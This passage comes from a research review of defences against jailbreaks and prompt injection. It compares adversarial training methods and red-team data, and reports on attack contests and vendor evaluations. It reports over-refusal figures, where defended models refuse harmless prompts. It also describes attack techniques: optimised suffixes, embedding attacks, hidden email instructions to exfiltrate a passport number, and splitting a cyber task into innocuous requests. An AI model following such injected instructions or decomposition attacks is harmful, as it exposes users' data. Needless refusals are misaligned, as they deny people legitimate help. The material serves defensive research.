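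The study did not include undefended Llama-3-8B-Instruct, so it can't show how much extra work each defence made for attackers. One attacker thought the LAT model was only slightly harder to break than ordinary Llama 3, but others found it harder than most models they had tested. Several complained that the defended models refused harmless questions.

The result is relevant to red-team prompt mixing, although that is not one of the four defences, because refusal training often uses short, single-turn conversations, as the researchers note. They released 537 successful conversations containing 2,912 prompts, an average of more than five each. Developers could train on these, but the set would still be fixed, and people could look for conversations unlike any in it.

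### Contests and expert tests in 2025 and 2026

More recent trials have involved many more attackers and stronger models. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a month-long public contest in March and April 2025 in which people attacked 22 leading models working as agents, which can use tools as well as write text. Organisers offered $171,800 in prizes. Anthropic's Claude models resisted the attacks best.

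OpenAI's o3 joined late, after the contestants had spent weeks practising on other models, and the organisers warn that this may have inflated the success rate of attacks against it. A model can therefore look weaker simply because it faces more experienced attackers.

*Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess, 2025) reports on a ten-day contest with 217 active players. About 98% completed the introductory task, but only about 34% completed the last one. Defences with several steps slowed players most. Some players may have stopped before reaching the last task, so the drop may reflect persistence as well as difficulty.

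Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses expert attackers and measures how long they take. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, it had found a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets past the safeguards for many different harmful requests, in every system it had tested. However, finding one for biological misuse took 40 times as long on one model as on another released six months earlier. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* reports that the time rose from minutes to several hours.

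That increase is far larger than the doubling in Redwood's study, but it applies to one category of request and two selected models. AISI cautions that safeguards vary between models. In May 2026, The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* reported that AISI's team needed about six hours to get hacking advice from the newest version of ChatGPT.

Researchers can also measure an attacker's effort in money, which covers computing costs as well as labour. In mid-2026, the research organisation FAR.AI estimated the cost to an attacker of finding a universal jailbreak for each of four models. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) puts it at about $58 and $278 for the two weaker models. For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the testers found no universal jailbreak below an estimated $14,000, according to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). FAR.AI used a toolkit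 of common attacks, so these are not purely human trials, and a skilled person might find a cheaper method.

Public contests now recur often enough to track changes over time. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists six rounds of one contest, held between late 2025 and August 2026 by the security company Gray Swan with government institutes and major developers. Contestants try to make agents take harmful actions by hiding instructions in material the agents read. Training a model on ordinary harmful requests does little to prepare it for this kind of attack.

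These recent trials don't measure how much of the added difficulty came from training on human-written attacks, because attackers may also have had to get past separate filters on prompts and replies. Redwood's study isolated the effect of training by changing only the classifier's data and then having the same contractors attack it again. An equivalent trial for a chatbot would compare two copies that differ only in whether their fine-tuning included red-team prompts.

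## Comparisons with training on generated attacks

Trials with human attackers are expensive, so most comparisons of training methods use automated attacks. By 2024 researchers also had the resources to generate attacks during training, and some compared the resulting models with models trained only on readable prompts. These experiments come closest to measuring what red-team prompt mixing loses by leaving out the inner search.

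### R2D2 and its pool of unfinished attacks

Mazeika and colleagues made GCG affordable in training with a method called R2D2 (Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense). They keep a pool of 180 attack prompts, each with the opening of a harmful reply that the attack should produce. Training repeats this cycle:

1. Draw eight attacks at random from the pool.
2. Run GCG on them for five steps against the current model, and put the improved versions back in the pool.
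3. Calculate two losses on the improved attacks. One falls as a fixed refusal becomes more likely, and the other falls as the harmful reply becomes less likely.
4. Add the usual fine-tuning loss on ordinary conversations, and update the model.
5. After every 50 updates, restart 20% of the attacks from scratch.

A full GCG search takes 500 steps, but here each attack gets five steps about once every 22 updates. This can be enough because the model changes little between updates, so an attack that nearly worked is a good starting point for the next search. The restarts keep the attacks varied.

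The training started from the Mistral 7B base model and took 16 hours on eight A100s. Zephyr 7B, a chatbot that answers most plain harmful requests, is built on the same base. When Mazeika and colleagues ran GCG against the finished model, it succeeded 5.9% of the time, compared with 31.8% against Llama 2 7B Chat. They ran a new search against the trained model, which is a harder test than the transferred suffix used in the 2023 experiment.

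The overall rates include requests for copyrighted text and requests that come with background material, but the table covers only the 200 self-contained requests. TAP, like PAIR, has a language model rewrite the request repeatedly, while AutoDAN evolves readable jailbreaks with a genetic algorithm.

| Attack | Zephyr 7B, ASR | R2D2, ASR | Llama 2 7B Chat, ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 83.0% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
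| GCG | 90.5% | 0.0% | 34.5% |
| AutoDAN | 97.5% | 10.5% | 0.5% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | 83.4% | 5.2% | 0.1% |
| PAIR | 70.0% | 57.5% | 7.5% |
| TAP | 83.0% | 76.5% | 5.5% |

Training on GCG suffixes also protected the model against human-written jailbreaks that were not in its training data. The training helped much less against PAIR and TAP. Mazeika and colleagues note that these attacks are unlike GCG, and suggest that general robustness may require training on several kinds of attack.

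Llama 2 7B Chat did better than R2D2 on every attack in the table except GCG. Meta trained Llama 2 with human red-teaming and released it before GCG was published. The two models differ in far more than their safety data, so this is only a hint that training on human prompts protects against different attacks than training on generated attacks does.

The comparison with Zephyr also lacks a control. R2D2 reduced the attack success rate on plain requests from 83% to 1%, so the model learned to refuse requests that Zephyr usually failed to refuse. This may explain some of its gains on other attacks. Training a second model on the same requests without suffixes would have shown how much GCG added.

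On MT-Bench, which scores conversational ability out of 10, R2D2 got 6.0 and Mistral 7B Instruct got 6.5. Mazeika and colleagues took this as a sign that the training preserved general performance. *MixAT* makes the closer comparison with Zephyr and reports a larger gap, with 5.0 for R2D2 and 6.1 for Zephyr. R2D2 also answered only 33.6% of the harmless XSTest prompts, compared with 98.8% for Zephyr, a severe drop that the MT-Bench scores barely reflect.

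### Attacks on the embeddings

Continuous adversarial training (CAT), the method of Xhonneux and colleagues, attacks the prompt's embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent its tokens inside the model. For a harmful request x and a harmful reply h, the attack starts with a small change δ to the embeddings and repeats the step

$$\delta \leftarrow \delta + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_\delta \log p_\theta(h\mid x+\delta)\big)$$

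where α is the step size. Each step makes the harmful reply more likely. This is the gradient method from image recognition, with embeddings in place of pixels. The researchers take ten steps and limit the change to each token's embedding. For the 7-billion-parameter models, the limit was between 5% and 7.5% of an average embedding's size. They then train the model to refuse the altered prompt, with ordinary conversations alongside.

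CAT trains on altered embeddings, most of which correspond to no real token, so nobody could type these attacks. The training still reduced the success of the text attacks GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR on Gemma and Zephyr, although PAIR remained effective against Phi-3-Mini and Mistral 7B.

Xhonneux and colleagues also ran the kind of control that R2D2 lacked. They fine-tuned Gemma with a related method, CAPO, which limits how far the model drifts from the original. They then repeated the training without the attacks, and this did not make the model more robust. Gemma had already learned to refuse plain requests, so further training on them may have had little effect. Still, the result shows that the gains in that experiment came from the attacks and not just from the extra fine-tuning.

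They estimate that their training took at least 299 times less computation than R2D2. That figure assumes 2,000 updates for R2D2, but Mazeika and colleagues report 500, which would reduce the ratio to about 75. The difference in dollar cost is smaller still, perhaps because GCG can test many candidates in parallel and so uses a GPU efficiently. *MixAT* estimates the cost at $192 for R2D2 and $20 for CAT.

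Robustness results also vary between papers. Xhonneux and colleagues found that PAIR succeeded 40% of the time against R2D2 and 10% against Zephyr trained with CAT. *MixAT* reports the reverse ranking for released versions of both models, with 7.5% for R2D2 and 42.5% for the CAT model. Each evaluation used only 40 requests, but chance is unlikely to explain such a large reversal. Differences in the chat template or the PAIR setup are more likely causes. A ranking from one benchmark run is therefore weak evidence when the attack depends on another language model.

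### Readable prompts with and without an inner attack

MixAT starts with machine-written paraphrases of requests, each using one of 40 persuasion strategies. It then attacks the paraphrase's embeddings, as in CAT, and trains the model to refuse the result. Half the batches use paraphrases and half use the plain requests.

The study includes a simpler model trained only on the paraphrases, with no attack on their embeddings. This is the most useful part of the study for the question of human prompts because, like red-team prompt mixing, it uses readable prompts unaltered. The table gives the results for Zephyr 7B. "Any attack" counts a request as answered if at least one of seven methods, including TAP and AutoDAN, worked.

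| Training | Plain request, ASR | Persuasion, ASR | PAIR, ASR | Human jailbreaks, ASR | GCG, ASR | Any attack, ASR | XSTest answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.0% | 87.5% | 97.5% | 100% | 85.0% | 100% | 98.8% |
| R2D2 | 7.5% | 65.0% | 7.5% | 45.0% | 0.0% | 77.5% | 33.6% |
| CAT | 2.5% | 40.0% | 42.5% | 5.0% | 5.0% | 70.0% | 50.8% |
| Paraphrases only | 17.5% | 2.5% | 15.0% | 57.5% | 55.0% | 77.5% | 94.0% |
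| MixAT | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 5.0% | 12.5% | 15.0% | 74.0% |
| MixAT with GCG | 2.5% | 0.0% | 5.0% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 7.5% | 56.4% |

Training on paraphrases alone nearly stopped the persuasion attack, as expected since the model had trained on that attack, and also greatly reduced the success of PAIR. It was much less effective against GCG, and on Llama-3-8B it did not help at all, with a GCG success rate of 47.5% before training and 52.5% after. It caused by far the least over-refusal. The model still answered more plain requests than models trained with the other methods, probably because it saw none in training.

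Results for larger models were less consistent. On Qwen2.5-32B, training on paraphrases alone lowered the persuasion attack's success rate only from 60% to 35%. PAIR still succeeded 92.5% of the time and human-written jailbreaks 100%. Full MixAT reduced the rate at which any attack succeeded to 7.5% on the same model, so the weakness came from training only on paraphrases, not from an inability of the model to learn refusals.

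Surprisingly, training data does not always have to be readable to defend against readable attacks. CAT reduced the success rate of human-written jailbreaks on Zephyr from 100% to 5% without training on any jailbreaks, while training on readable paraphrases left it at 57.5%.

A possible explanation is that people's jailbreaks often wrap the harmful request in a story or a set of rules without changing its wording, and GCG also leaves the wording unchanged. A model that has learned to refuse the request under small disturbances may then recognise it in both kinds of attack. PAIR, TAP and the persuasion attack reword the request, which moves it further from what CAT trains on. R2D2's results in the first table fit this pattern, although none of these studies tested the explanation directly.

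Attacking the paraphrases, as MixAT does, also worked better than alternating between unaltered paraphrases and attacked plain requests. With alternation, at least one attack succeeded on 22.5% of requests for Zephyr and 37.5% for Llama-3-8B, compared with 15% and 25% for MixAT. These gaps are small given that there were only 40 requests, but they are in the same direction on both models.

*MixAT* also tests training on a fixed set of attacks, all generated in advance against the original model, instead of generating new attacks as the model changes. The share of requests for which at least one attack succeeded roughly doubled, from 12.5% to 25% on Zephyr and from 25% to 52.5% on Llama-3-8B. (The 12.5% differs from the 15% in the main results by one request.) Training on the fixed attacks still made the models considerably more robust.

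The whole training run is cheap by the standards of 2023:

| Training, Zephyr 7B | A100 GPU-hours | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|
| R2D2 | 128 | $192.00 |
| CAT | 13.3 | $20.00 |
| MixAT | 8.0 | $11.20 |
| Paraphrases only | 5.7 | $8.90 |

MixAT costs less than CAT here only because the researchers trained it for fewer steps. Adding embedding attacks to the paraphrases increased the cost by $2.30, so computing costs are no longer a reason to leave out the inner search when training a model of this size.

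### Natural prompts against local search

Hu and colleagues provide the clearest comparison, because they trained the same model with natural prompts, with embedding attacks, and with both. They call the combination distributional adversarial training (DAT), and it addresses both of the errors their theory describes.

The DAT experiments started with 100 harmful requests from HarmBench's training data. A diffusion language model wrote 1,000 prompts for each request, and the 16 that worked best on the model to be trained were kept. One version of Llama-3-8B was trained on these prompts unchanged. DAT also attacked the embeddings of each prompt for 20 steps.

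The test used 100 requests from JailbreakBench. The natural-language attack uses a diffusion model to fill in prompts, as the training did. The random-variation attack sends 1,000 versions of a request with scrambled words, changed capitals and altered characters. Hu and colleagues also sent each unaltered request 1,000 times. An attack succeeded if any attempt produced a reply that their judge scored above 0.5 for harm.

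| Training | Natural-language attack, ASR | PAIR, ASR | GCG, ASR | Random variation, ASR | Repeated plain request, ASR | Any attack, ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 30% | 39% | 99% | 33% | 100% |
| Natural prompts only | 23% | 13% | 20% | 88% | 4% | 88% |
| CAT | 88% | 13% | 4% | 0% | 0% | 88% |
| MixAT with GCG | 77% | 3% | 4% | 2% | 1% | 77% |
| Natural prompts with CAT (DAT) | 32% | 8% | 8% | 0% | 2% | 36% |

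Training on natural prompts cut the success rate of the natural-language attack from 98% to 23%, but GCG still succeeded 20% of the time and random variation 88%. CAT stopped random variation entirely and nearly stopped GCG, but the natural-language attack still succeeded 88% of the time. An attacker who could choose the method would have succeeded against either model on 88 of 100 requests. Combining the two kinds of training reduced that to 36.

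The 88% success rate for random variation understates how much training on the natural prompts helped. If every copy of a request had the same independent chance of success, a rate of 99% after 1,000 tries would mean about 0.46% per try, and 88% would mean about 0.21%. By this estimate, the training roughly halved the chance of success on each try, though anyone with a script could offset that by making more tries.

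MixAT's measured robustness depends heavily on which attacks are tested. In its developers' own tests, Llama-3-8B trained with MixAT and GCG answered 15% of requests under at least one attack. Hu and colleagues tested the released model and found a rate of 77%, nearly all of it from a kind of attack that the first evaluation had not included. They suggest that MixAT covers natural language poorly because it relies on attacks specific to the model. However, MixAT also uses paraphrases, which are natural language, so too little variety among them may be the better explanation.

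All three training methods made the model refuse more harmless prompts. The untrained model answered 66.0% of the 250 harmless prompts in XSTest, the model trained on natural prompts 53.6%, and the CAT and DAT models 46.4% each. With so few prompts, the gap of about 7 points between training on natural prompts alone and the other two methods could be chance, but the drop from 66.0% could not. *MixAT* reports 98% for the same untrained model, so these figures are comparable only within each study.

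Hu and colleagues also varied training strength to compare the methods at similar levels of over-refusal. DAT was more robust to the natural-language attack than CAT or MixAT at every level they tried, so its advantage did not come simply from refusing more.

DAT did better on Qwen2.5-14B, where at least one attack succeeded on 18% of requests, compared with 93% for CAT and 75% for MixAT with GCG. The drawback was also clearer on this model, which answered 46.4% of XSTest prompts after DAT, down from 74.8%. The CAT model answered 54.4%. Hu and colleagues do not report results for Qwen trained on natural prompts alone, so the central comparison is available for only one model.

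### How far the natural prompts stand in for human ones

In these studies, the version trained only on natural prompts is the closest to red-team prompt mixing. However, a language model wrote its prompts, and the researchers kept only the 1.6% that were most successful against the model they would then train. Anthropic's collection was not filtered this way, and its crowdworkers attacked older models.

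That filter matters a great deal. When Hu and colleagues trained DAT on the 16 worst prompts for each request instead of the 16 best, the model resisted the natural-language attack on 39% of requests rather than 78%, at the same level of over-refusal. Training on one good prompt per request gave 46%, which was better than 16 bad prompts but worse than 16 good ones.

If human-written prompts behave the same way, a developer would gain more from a small set of prompts that work on the current model than from a large archive in which only some do. However, in the tests on self-mined hard prompts described earlier, the hardest jailbreaks also caused the most over-refusal.

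The test also favours the natural prompts in another way. The training prompts and the natural-language attack came from the same technique, and the same judge selected the training prompts and scored the results. The fall to 23% therefore partly reflects training on similar attacks, even though the requests were new. PAIR is a fairer test because it uses a different language model and method. It succeeded 13% of the time against both the model trained on natural prompts alone and the one trained with CAT, so natural prompts had no advantage there.

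There is bias in both directions. A person can invent a role play, spread a request over several messages or borrow a trick from another language, and the diffusion model may do little of that. A large and varied human collection might therefore cover forms that 1,600 generated prompts miss. Researchers could test this by training four matched copies of one model, two on successful human prompts and two on generated ones, using the embedding attack for one copy in each pair. They could then test all four on jailbreaks from people who contributed to neither set.

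Against GCG and random variation, an unfiltered human collection would probably do no better than these prompts, which filtering had made unusually strong.

### Later results in 2026

One line of work keeps the embedding attacks but gives more weight to those that come closest to succeeding. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* does this by replacing the average loss over a batch with

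$$\tau \log\!\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} e^{L_i/\tau}\right)$$

where Lᵢ is the loss on attack i and τ sets how strongly training favours the hard cases. If two attacks have losses of 1 and 3, the harder one gets about 7.4 times the weight when τ is 1, but only 1.2 times when τ is 10. The method adjusts τ during training.

On Mistral 7B, this lowered CAPO's average attack success rate from 44.1% to 20.6%, with almost no extra refusals. On Zephyr, it lowered the rate from 22.6% to 12.1%, but the share of simple harmless requests that the model answered fell from 97.5% to 47.5%. The researchers tested plain requests, human-written jailbreaks, AutoDAN and GCG, but not PAIR or the diffusion-written prompts, so the results don't show whether weighting helps where CAT is weakest.

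Other methods attack the model's internal activations instead of its input. *Target-Free Latent Safety Alignment* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that such attacks usually push the model towards one fixed harmful reply, so training covers only one way of failing. The researchers instead add one of many learned directions to the activations in an early layer and measure how a later layer shifts. They choose directions that each cause a large shift, similar across requests but different from the shifts caused by the other directions, and train the model to refuse with any of them added.

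The search scores a set of directions by the nuclear norm, the sum of the singular values of a matrix whose columns are the average shifts. Two shifts of length 1 score about 1.41 if they point in the same direction and 2 if they are at right angles, so the score favors distinct ways to break the model. The search doesn't need an example of a harmful reply.

Chen and colleagues retested several earlier methods, including DAT, and measured average harmfulness on a 100-point scale rather than attack success rates. The table shows some of their results for Llama-3-8B. The code attack hides a harmful request in a programming task, and the last column uses harmless prompts from OR-Bench, an over-refusal test.

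| Training | GCG | Multilingual attack | Code attack | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.8 | 10.0 | 22.3 | 10.0% |
| One fixed harmful target | 4.5 | 4.2 | 19.2 | 38.4% |
| DAT | 3.3 | 4.1 | 19.0 | 27.4% |
| Many learned directions | 2.2 | 3.5 | 8.3 | 19.5% |

DAT did well against GCG and across languages but barely reduced harm from the code attack. The same was true on Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral 7B. Combining natural prompts with a local search therefore still leaves models vulnerable, at least to disguises far from ordinary prose. Training with many directions reduced the code attack's score by more than half on all three models. It caused less over-refusal than DAT on two of them and slightly more on Mistral. Chen and colleagues trained on other harmless prompts from OR-Bench, which may have improved their refusal rates.

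They also trained Qwen2.5-7B on the same data with no attack on the activations, which amounts to fine-tuning on harmful requests paired with refusals. Of the four versions they compared, this one reached the lowest training loss, and reached it fastest, but it was much more vulnerable to jailbreaks than the versions trained with varied attacks. A version with 64 dissimilar directions did as well as one with all 512, so variety seems to have mattered more than the number of directions.

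None of these methods makes a model robust to every change that an attacker with access to its parameters could make. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) reports that attacks with free control of the embeddings essentially always succeed, whatever the defence. The successful attacks hardly changed the embeddings' length or direction. The researchers could tell defences apart only by restricting the attacker to a small share of the numbers in each embedding, such as 112 of 3,584 in Gemma 2 9B. Their attacks ran for 500 steps, while CAT trains against ten-step attacks.

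## Evidence from deployed models

The comparisons so far used open models small enough for researchers to train several copies. Only the developer of a commercial model can do the same with it, so everyone else has to rely on what the developer publishes and on attacks against the released model.

### How attacks enter training now

Developers can pair collected attacks with safe replies for fine-tuning, gather preferences between replies to them, have a language model write variations, or use them to train a separate filter. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each described part of what they do, and most of the training attacks they describe are machine-written.

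Human red-teaming exercises produce useful examples, but OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) reports that they cannot supply enough attacks, or enough variety, for training. GPT-Red is a language model that OpenAI trained to attack other models. It earned a reward each time it made a defending model fail, while the defenders earned rewards for resisting and finishing their original task. OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, and had used earlier versions of the attacker on each main model since GPT-5.3. This restores some of the search for attacks that is missing when developers only mix human-written red-team prompts into the training data.

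In a test against GPT-5.1, GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios and human red-teamers in 13%. A year earlier, Nasr and colleagues had written that expert humans routinely outperformed automated attacks. But the GPT-5.1 test covered only prompt injection, and SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that GPT-Red is weak at attacks that unfold over several turns. People used such attacks to break most of the defended Llama models in the trials described earlier.

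Human attacks are still useful as examples for automated attackers to imitate. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes training for an agent that operates a web browser. An automated attacker looks for weaknesses, and OpenAI prioritizes training against the attacks that currently succeed. OpenAI also feeds techniques used by real attackers into this process. The automated attacker found some strategies that had not appeared in the company's human red-teaming.

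OpenAI discloses less about how it trains models to refuse harmful requests. Its *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra credits "new robustness safety training techniques" without describing them. A summary of the training content lists synthetic data and human-generated text, but these categories are too broad to show whether red-team prompts are among them. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), half the prompts in OpenAI's fixed jailbreak tests came from an attacker model that OpenAI had not used to generate training data, which implies that other attacker models had written some of that data.

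Anthropic hires workers to choose between replies, evaluate safety and attack its models, according to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1. The card doesn't say whether the workers' attacks become fine-tuning examples. Its account of the training process says only that post-training aimed to align the model's behaviour with the values in Claude's constitution, a document Anthropic wrote.

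Anthropic describes the filter it uses against cyberattacks in more detail. A probe reads Claude's internal activations and flags anything related to cybersecurity, and a second language model then helps decide whether to block the conversation. To build the second model's training data, Anthropic started with a set of harmful exchanges, altered them to resemble the jailbreaks it worried about most, and then repeatedly added attacks from automated red-teamers. It does not say who wrote the original exchanges.

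None of these documents shows whether either company still mixes human-written prompts directly into fine-tuning, or at what rate.

### Training Gemini to ignore hidden instructions

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a more detailed account from Google DeepMind, describes training Gemini 2.5 to ignore instructions hidden in material it retrieves. In one test, a user asks Gemini to summarize an email that contains instructions to send the user's passport number to an attacker. The attack succeeds only if Gemini issues a working command to send the number.

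Ignoring instructions hidden in a text is a different skill from refusing harmful requests, because the model should carry on summarizing the text. Shi and colleagues point out that even a perfectly safe model could follow hidden instructions, since they can look like legitimate ones.

Shi and colleagues found their first successful attacks by hand but trained the model on generated ones, because manual writing was too slow to keep up with new versions of the model. They also warn that a model trained on a limited set of manual attacks may fail against new ones, even in the same scenario.

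The researchers used three methods to search for attacks. In the actor-critic method, one language model writes an attack and another suggests improvements, guided by how likely Gemini is to comply. Beam search adds random tokens and keeps those that make success more likely, much as GCG does but without gradients. The third method, a version of TAP, produces readable attacks and needs only Gemini's replies. They then gave successful attacks to a language model, which wrote thousands of variations for other situations.

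To get a safe reply to each attack, Google DeepMind added a warning to Gemini's prompt and kept the reply only if it ignored the hidden instructions and did what the user had asked. It fine-tuned the model on the attacks paired with these replies and also used reinforcement learning. The training data included the email tool but not the calendar tool, so the calendar tests show whether the training also helped with a tool it hadn't covered.

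The researchers then ran new searches against the trained model:

| Tool | Attack method | Gemini 2.0, ASR | Gemini 2.5, ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email | TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% |
| Email | Actor-critic | 66.2% | 40.8% |
| Email | Beam search | 74.8% | 4.2% |
| Calendar | TAP | 100% | 94.6% |
| Calendar | Actor-critic | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Calendar | Beam search | 98.6% | 0% |

The training more than halved the average rate, from 89% to 42%. Shi and colleagues call this a reduction of about 47%, but it is a reduction of 47 percentage points.

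Most of the gain came against beam search, whose attacks contain random tokens. TAP still succeeded nearly every time with the calendar tool, and it found its best attack with half the queries it had needed against Gemini 2.0. R2D2 similarly stopped GCG but not TAP. Training on generated attacks therefore doesn't guarantee protection against readable ones, even when the training data include them.

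The model looked much more robust on a fixed test, in which the researchers replayed 1,799 prompts containing attacks developed against Gemini 2.0, using five tools that were absent from the training data. The attack success rate fell from 92% to 18%. Shi and colleagues say that without the new searches they would have overestimated the model's robustness.

They also tested the warning as a defence in its own right, by placing it after the retrieved material. These are the results for TAP with the calendar tool:

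| Model | No warning, ASR | With warning, ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 | 100% | 10.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 94.6% | 6.2% |

In this scenario the warning had a far larger effect than the training. But a model that follows the warning will not reveal private information, and users sometimes want an assistant to share their details with someone they trust.

The study has no copy of Gemini 2.5 without the adversarial training, so the tables compare two model generations that differ in many other ways. Shi and colleagues think Gemini 2.5's greater capability probably made it more susceptible to readable attacks. If so, the training helped more than the figures suggest. Without a copy to compare against, a high score on a public leaderboard shows that the trained model was useful, but not whether the training made it less useful than it would have been.

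### Refusals after a change of style

Outsiders can test whether a commercial model's refusals generalise by rewording requests that it normally refuses. Galisai, Cifani and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark*, did this with harmful requests from AILuminate, a standard safety benchmark. They used the language model DeepSeek-V3.2 to rewrite each request in five styles: a cyberpunk tale, bureaucratic prose, a fragmented text to interpret, a theological debate and a stream-of-consciousness memoir. To each prompt they added a request for an analysis that would reveal the hidden content.

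Researchers sent the red-team prompts to 31 models from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Each attack was a single message, so the attacker could not respond to a refusal. Three language models judged each reply by majority vote, and people reviewed uncertain cases.

Rewriting the requests raised their success rate from 3.84% to about 55%. Rates by style ranged from 36.8% for the memoir to 64.7% for the theological debate. The past-tense study found a similar weakness in 2024 using a much simpler change of wording.

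Models differed widely. These are some of the results for rewritten requests:

| Model | ASR |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 9.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.6% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 22.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 30.2% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 63.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 73.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 81.0% |

The low rates for Claude show that a model can still refuse requests when their style changes, although developers have since replaced several of these models. GPT-5.4 did worse than its smaller version, so a more capable model isn't necessarily better at refusing disguised requests.

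The judging method probably inflates the rates for rewritten requests. Galisai and colleagues told the judges to mark a reply as unsafe whenever they were uncertain, and showed them the reply without the request. A literary analysis that describes a vague or fictional procedure is harder to classify than a plain refusal. But the rate for the original requests was only 3.84% under the same rules, and uncertainty alone is unlikely to explain the gap of 51 percentage points.

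The result fits the idea that models learn to refuse familiar forms of request better than they learn the concept of harm. It is only weak evidence about human-written training prompts in particular, because a developer might have left out theological debates whether they used thousands of such prompts or none.

### Searching for a harmful system prompt

Shamsi, Chekuru and colleagues (2026), in *When Prompt Optimization Becomes Jailbreaking*, left the harmful requests unchanged and searched for a system prompt that would elicit more dangerous replies. A system prompt is the set of instructions that an application's developer places before a user's message. They used three tools that normally improve prompts for ordinary tasks. Each tool generates a system prompt, then uses the model's responses to try to improve it. Here, improvement meant a higher danger score, which GPT-5.1 gave each reply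 on a scale from 0 to 1.

The researchers ran the search on 150 harmful prompts from two public benchmarks. The starting system prompt contained only an instruction to answer the question.

| Model | Average danger score at the start | After the most effective search |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 0.046 | 0.347 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.090 | 0.792 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.215 | 0.623 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.645 | 0.774 |

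Qwen looked safer than Llama before the search, but afterwards it had the highest score of the four models. A fixed test can therefore mislead a developer about both how safe each model is and which one is safer.

These averages, like the harm scores that Bianchi and colleagues reported, can't be converted into attack success rates. The search also aimed to raise scores from the same judge, GPT-5.1, so it may have found replies that the judge overrates. Shamsi and colleagues checked 25 replies by hand and agreed with the scores, but that is a small sample.

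The attack also requires control of the system prompt, which developers building on a commercial model usually have but users of a company's chatbot do not.

### Which defence did the work

When a model answers an attack or refuses it, an outsider usually can't tell which defence failed or succeeded. OpenAI describes its protection as a combination of trained refusals, filters and later detection of misuse. If a filter checks replies before users see them, the success rate against the whole system is

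$$\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{system}}=\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{model}}\times P(\text{filter misses the reply}\mid\text{model complies})$$

An attack success rate of 1% could mean that the model complies half the time and the filter catches 98% of its harmful replies. It could also mean that the model complies 1% of the time and the filter catches nothing. Developers may have used red-team prompts to train the model, the filter, both or neither.

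Even a test without filters may not isolate training. Anthropic tested its models on clearly harmful requests with its production filters off, first with no system prompt and then with the one it uses on claude.ai, its consumer site. The table gives the share of replies that assisted with the harm:

| Model | No system prompt | On claude.ai |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 5.33% | 0.47% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.66% | 1.46% |
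| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.33% | 0.80% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 3.06% | 0.46% |

Fable 5.1 did worst of the four models without a system prompt and almost tied for best with one. Its failure rate changed more than tenfold between the two tests, although its training was the same in both. Anthropic says it grades these replies conservatively and that many of the failures contained advice meant to reduce harm.

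When a filter flags a request about cybersecurity or biology, Fable 5.1 usually passes it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which writes the reply. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page describes similar routing for that model. In a prompt injection test by Gray Swan, Opus 4.8 handled 23% of Fable 5.1's runs, including about half of the runs involving code. The attack success rate was about the same for both models, but only five attacks succeeded in more than 7,000 runs.

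That test used a fixed set of attacks, selected from public contests because they worked on many models. Fable 5.1 failed in 1.0% of cases when the attacker had 15 attempts, and in 0.3% for coding tasks. Gray Swan also trained an automated attacker on 40 other coding scenarios, using earlier Claude models as targets, and gave it 200 attempts at each. The attacker succeeded at least once in 31 of the 40 scenarios, or 18 when a probe that looks for hidden instructions was added. The two tests differ in their scenarios and number of attempts, but a developer who had seen only the first result would have had little reason to expect the second.

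GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of prompts in OpenAI's tests of cyber jailbreaks, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. But earlier models were bound to do badly on OpenAI's fixed jailbreak tests, because OpenAI built the tests from attacks designed to break those models.

To reduce this problem, OpenAI tested Astra against attackers it had kept out of training. Some of them held conversations with Astra and changed tactics in response to its answers, and Astra resisted them better than earlier models did. OpenAI ran these tests without its production filters, so the results are better evidence than most that something in Astra's training helped. They don't show which part helped, because OpenAI does not report results for a version of Astra trained without the attacks.

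Astra also resisted human-written attacks better than GPT-5.6 Sol did. On 1,810 attacks from Gray Swan's contests, the estimated success rate over 15 attempts was 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for Sol. These attacks were used for testing, and the published account does not show whether similar ones were in the training data. The tested version of Astra also had safeguards enabled.

Some attacks succeed even though each defence works as intended. Testers from Trajectory Labs, hired by Anthropic, spent about 74 hours attacking Fable 5.1's cyber safeguards. In four sessions they produced a working exploit by dividing the task into requests that each looked defensive or educational, and having a less capable model supply the critical steps. Anthropic's policy allows each of those requests on its own, and none of them revealed the overall goal to Fable 5.1. Training the model to refuse harmful prompts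 could not have prevented this without also making it refuse legitimate work.
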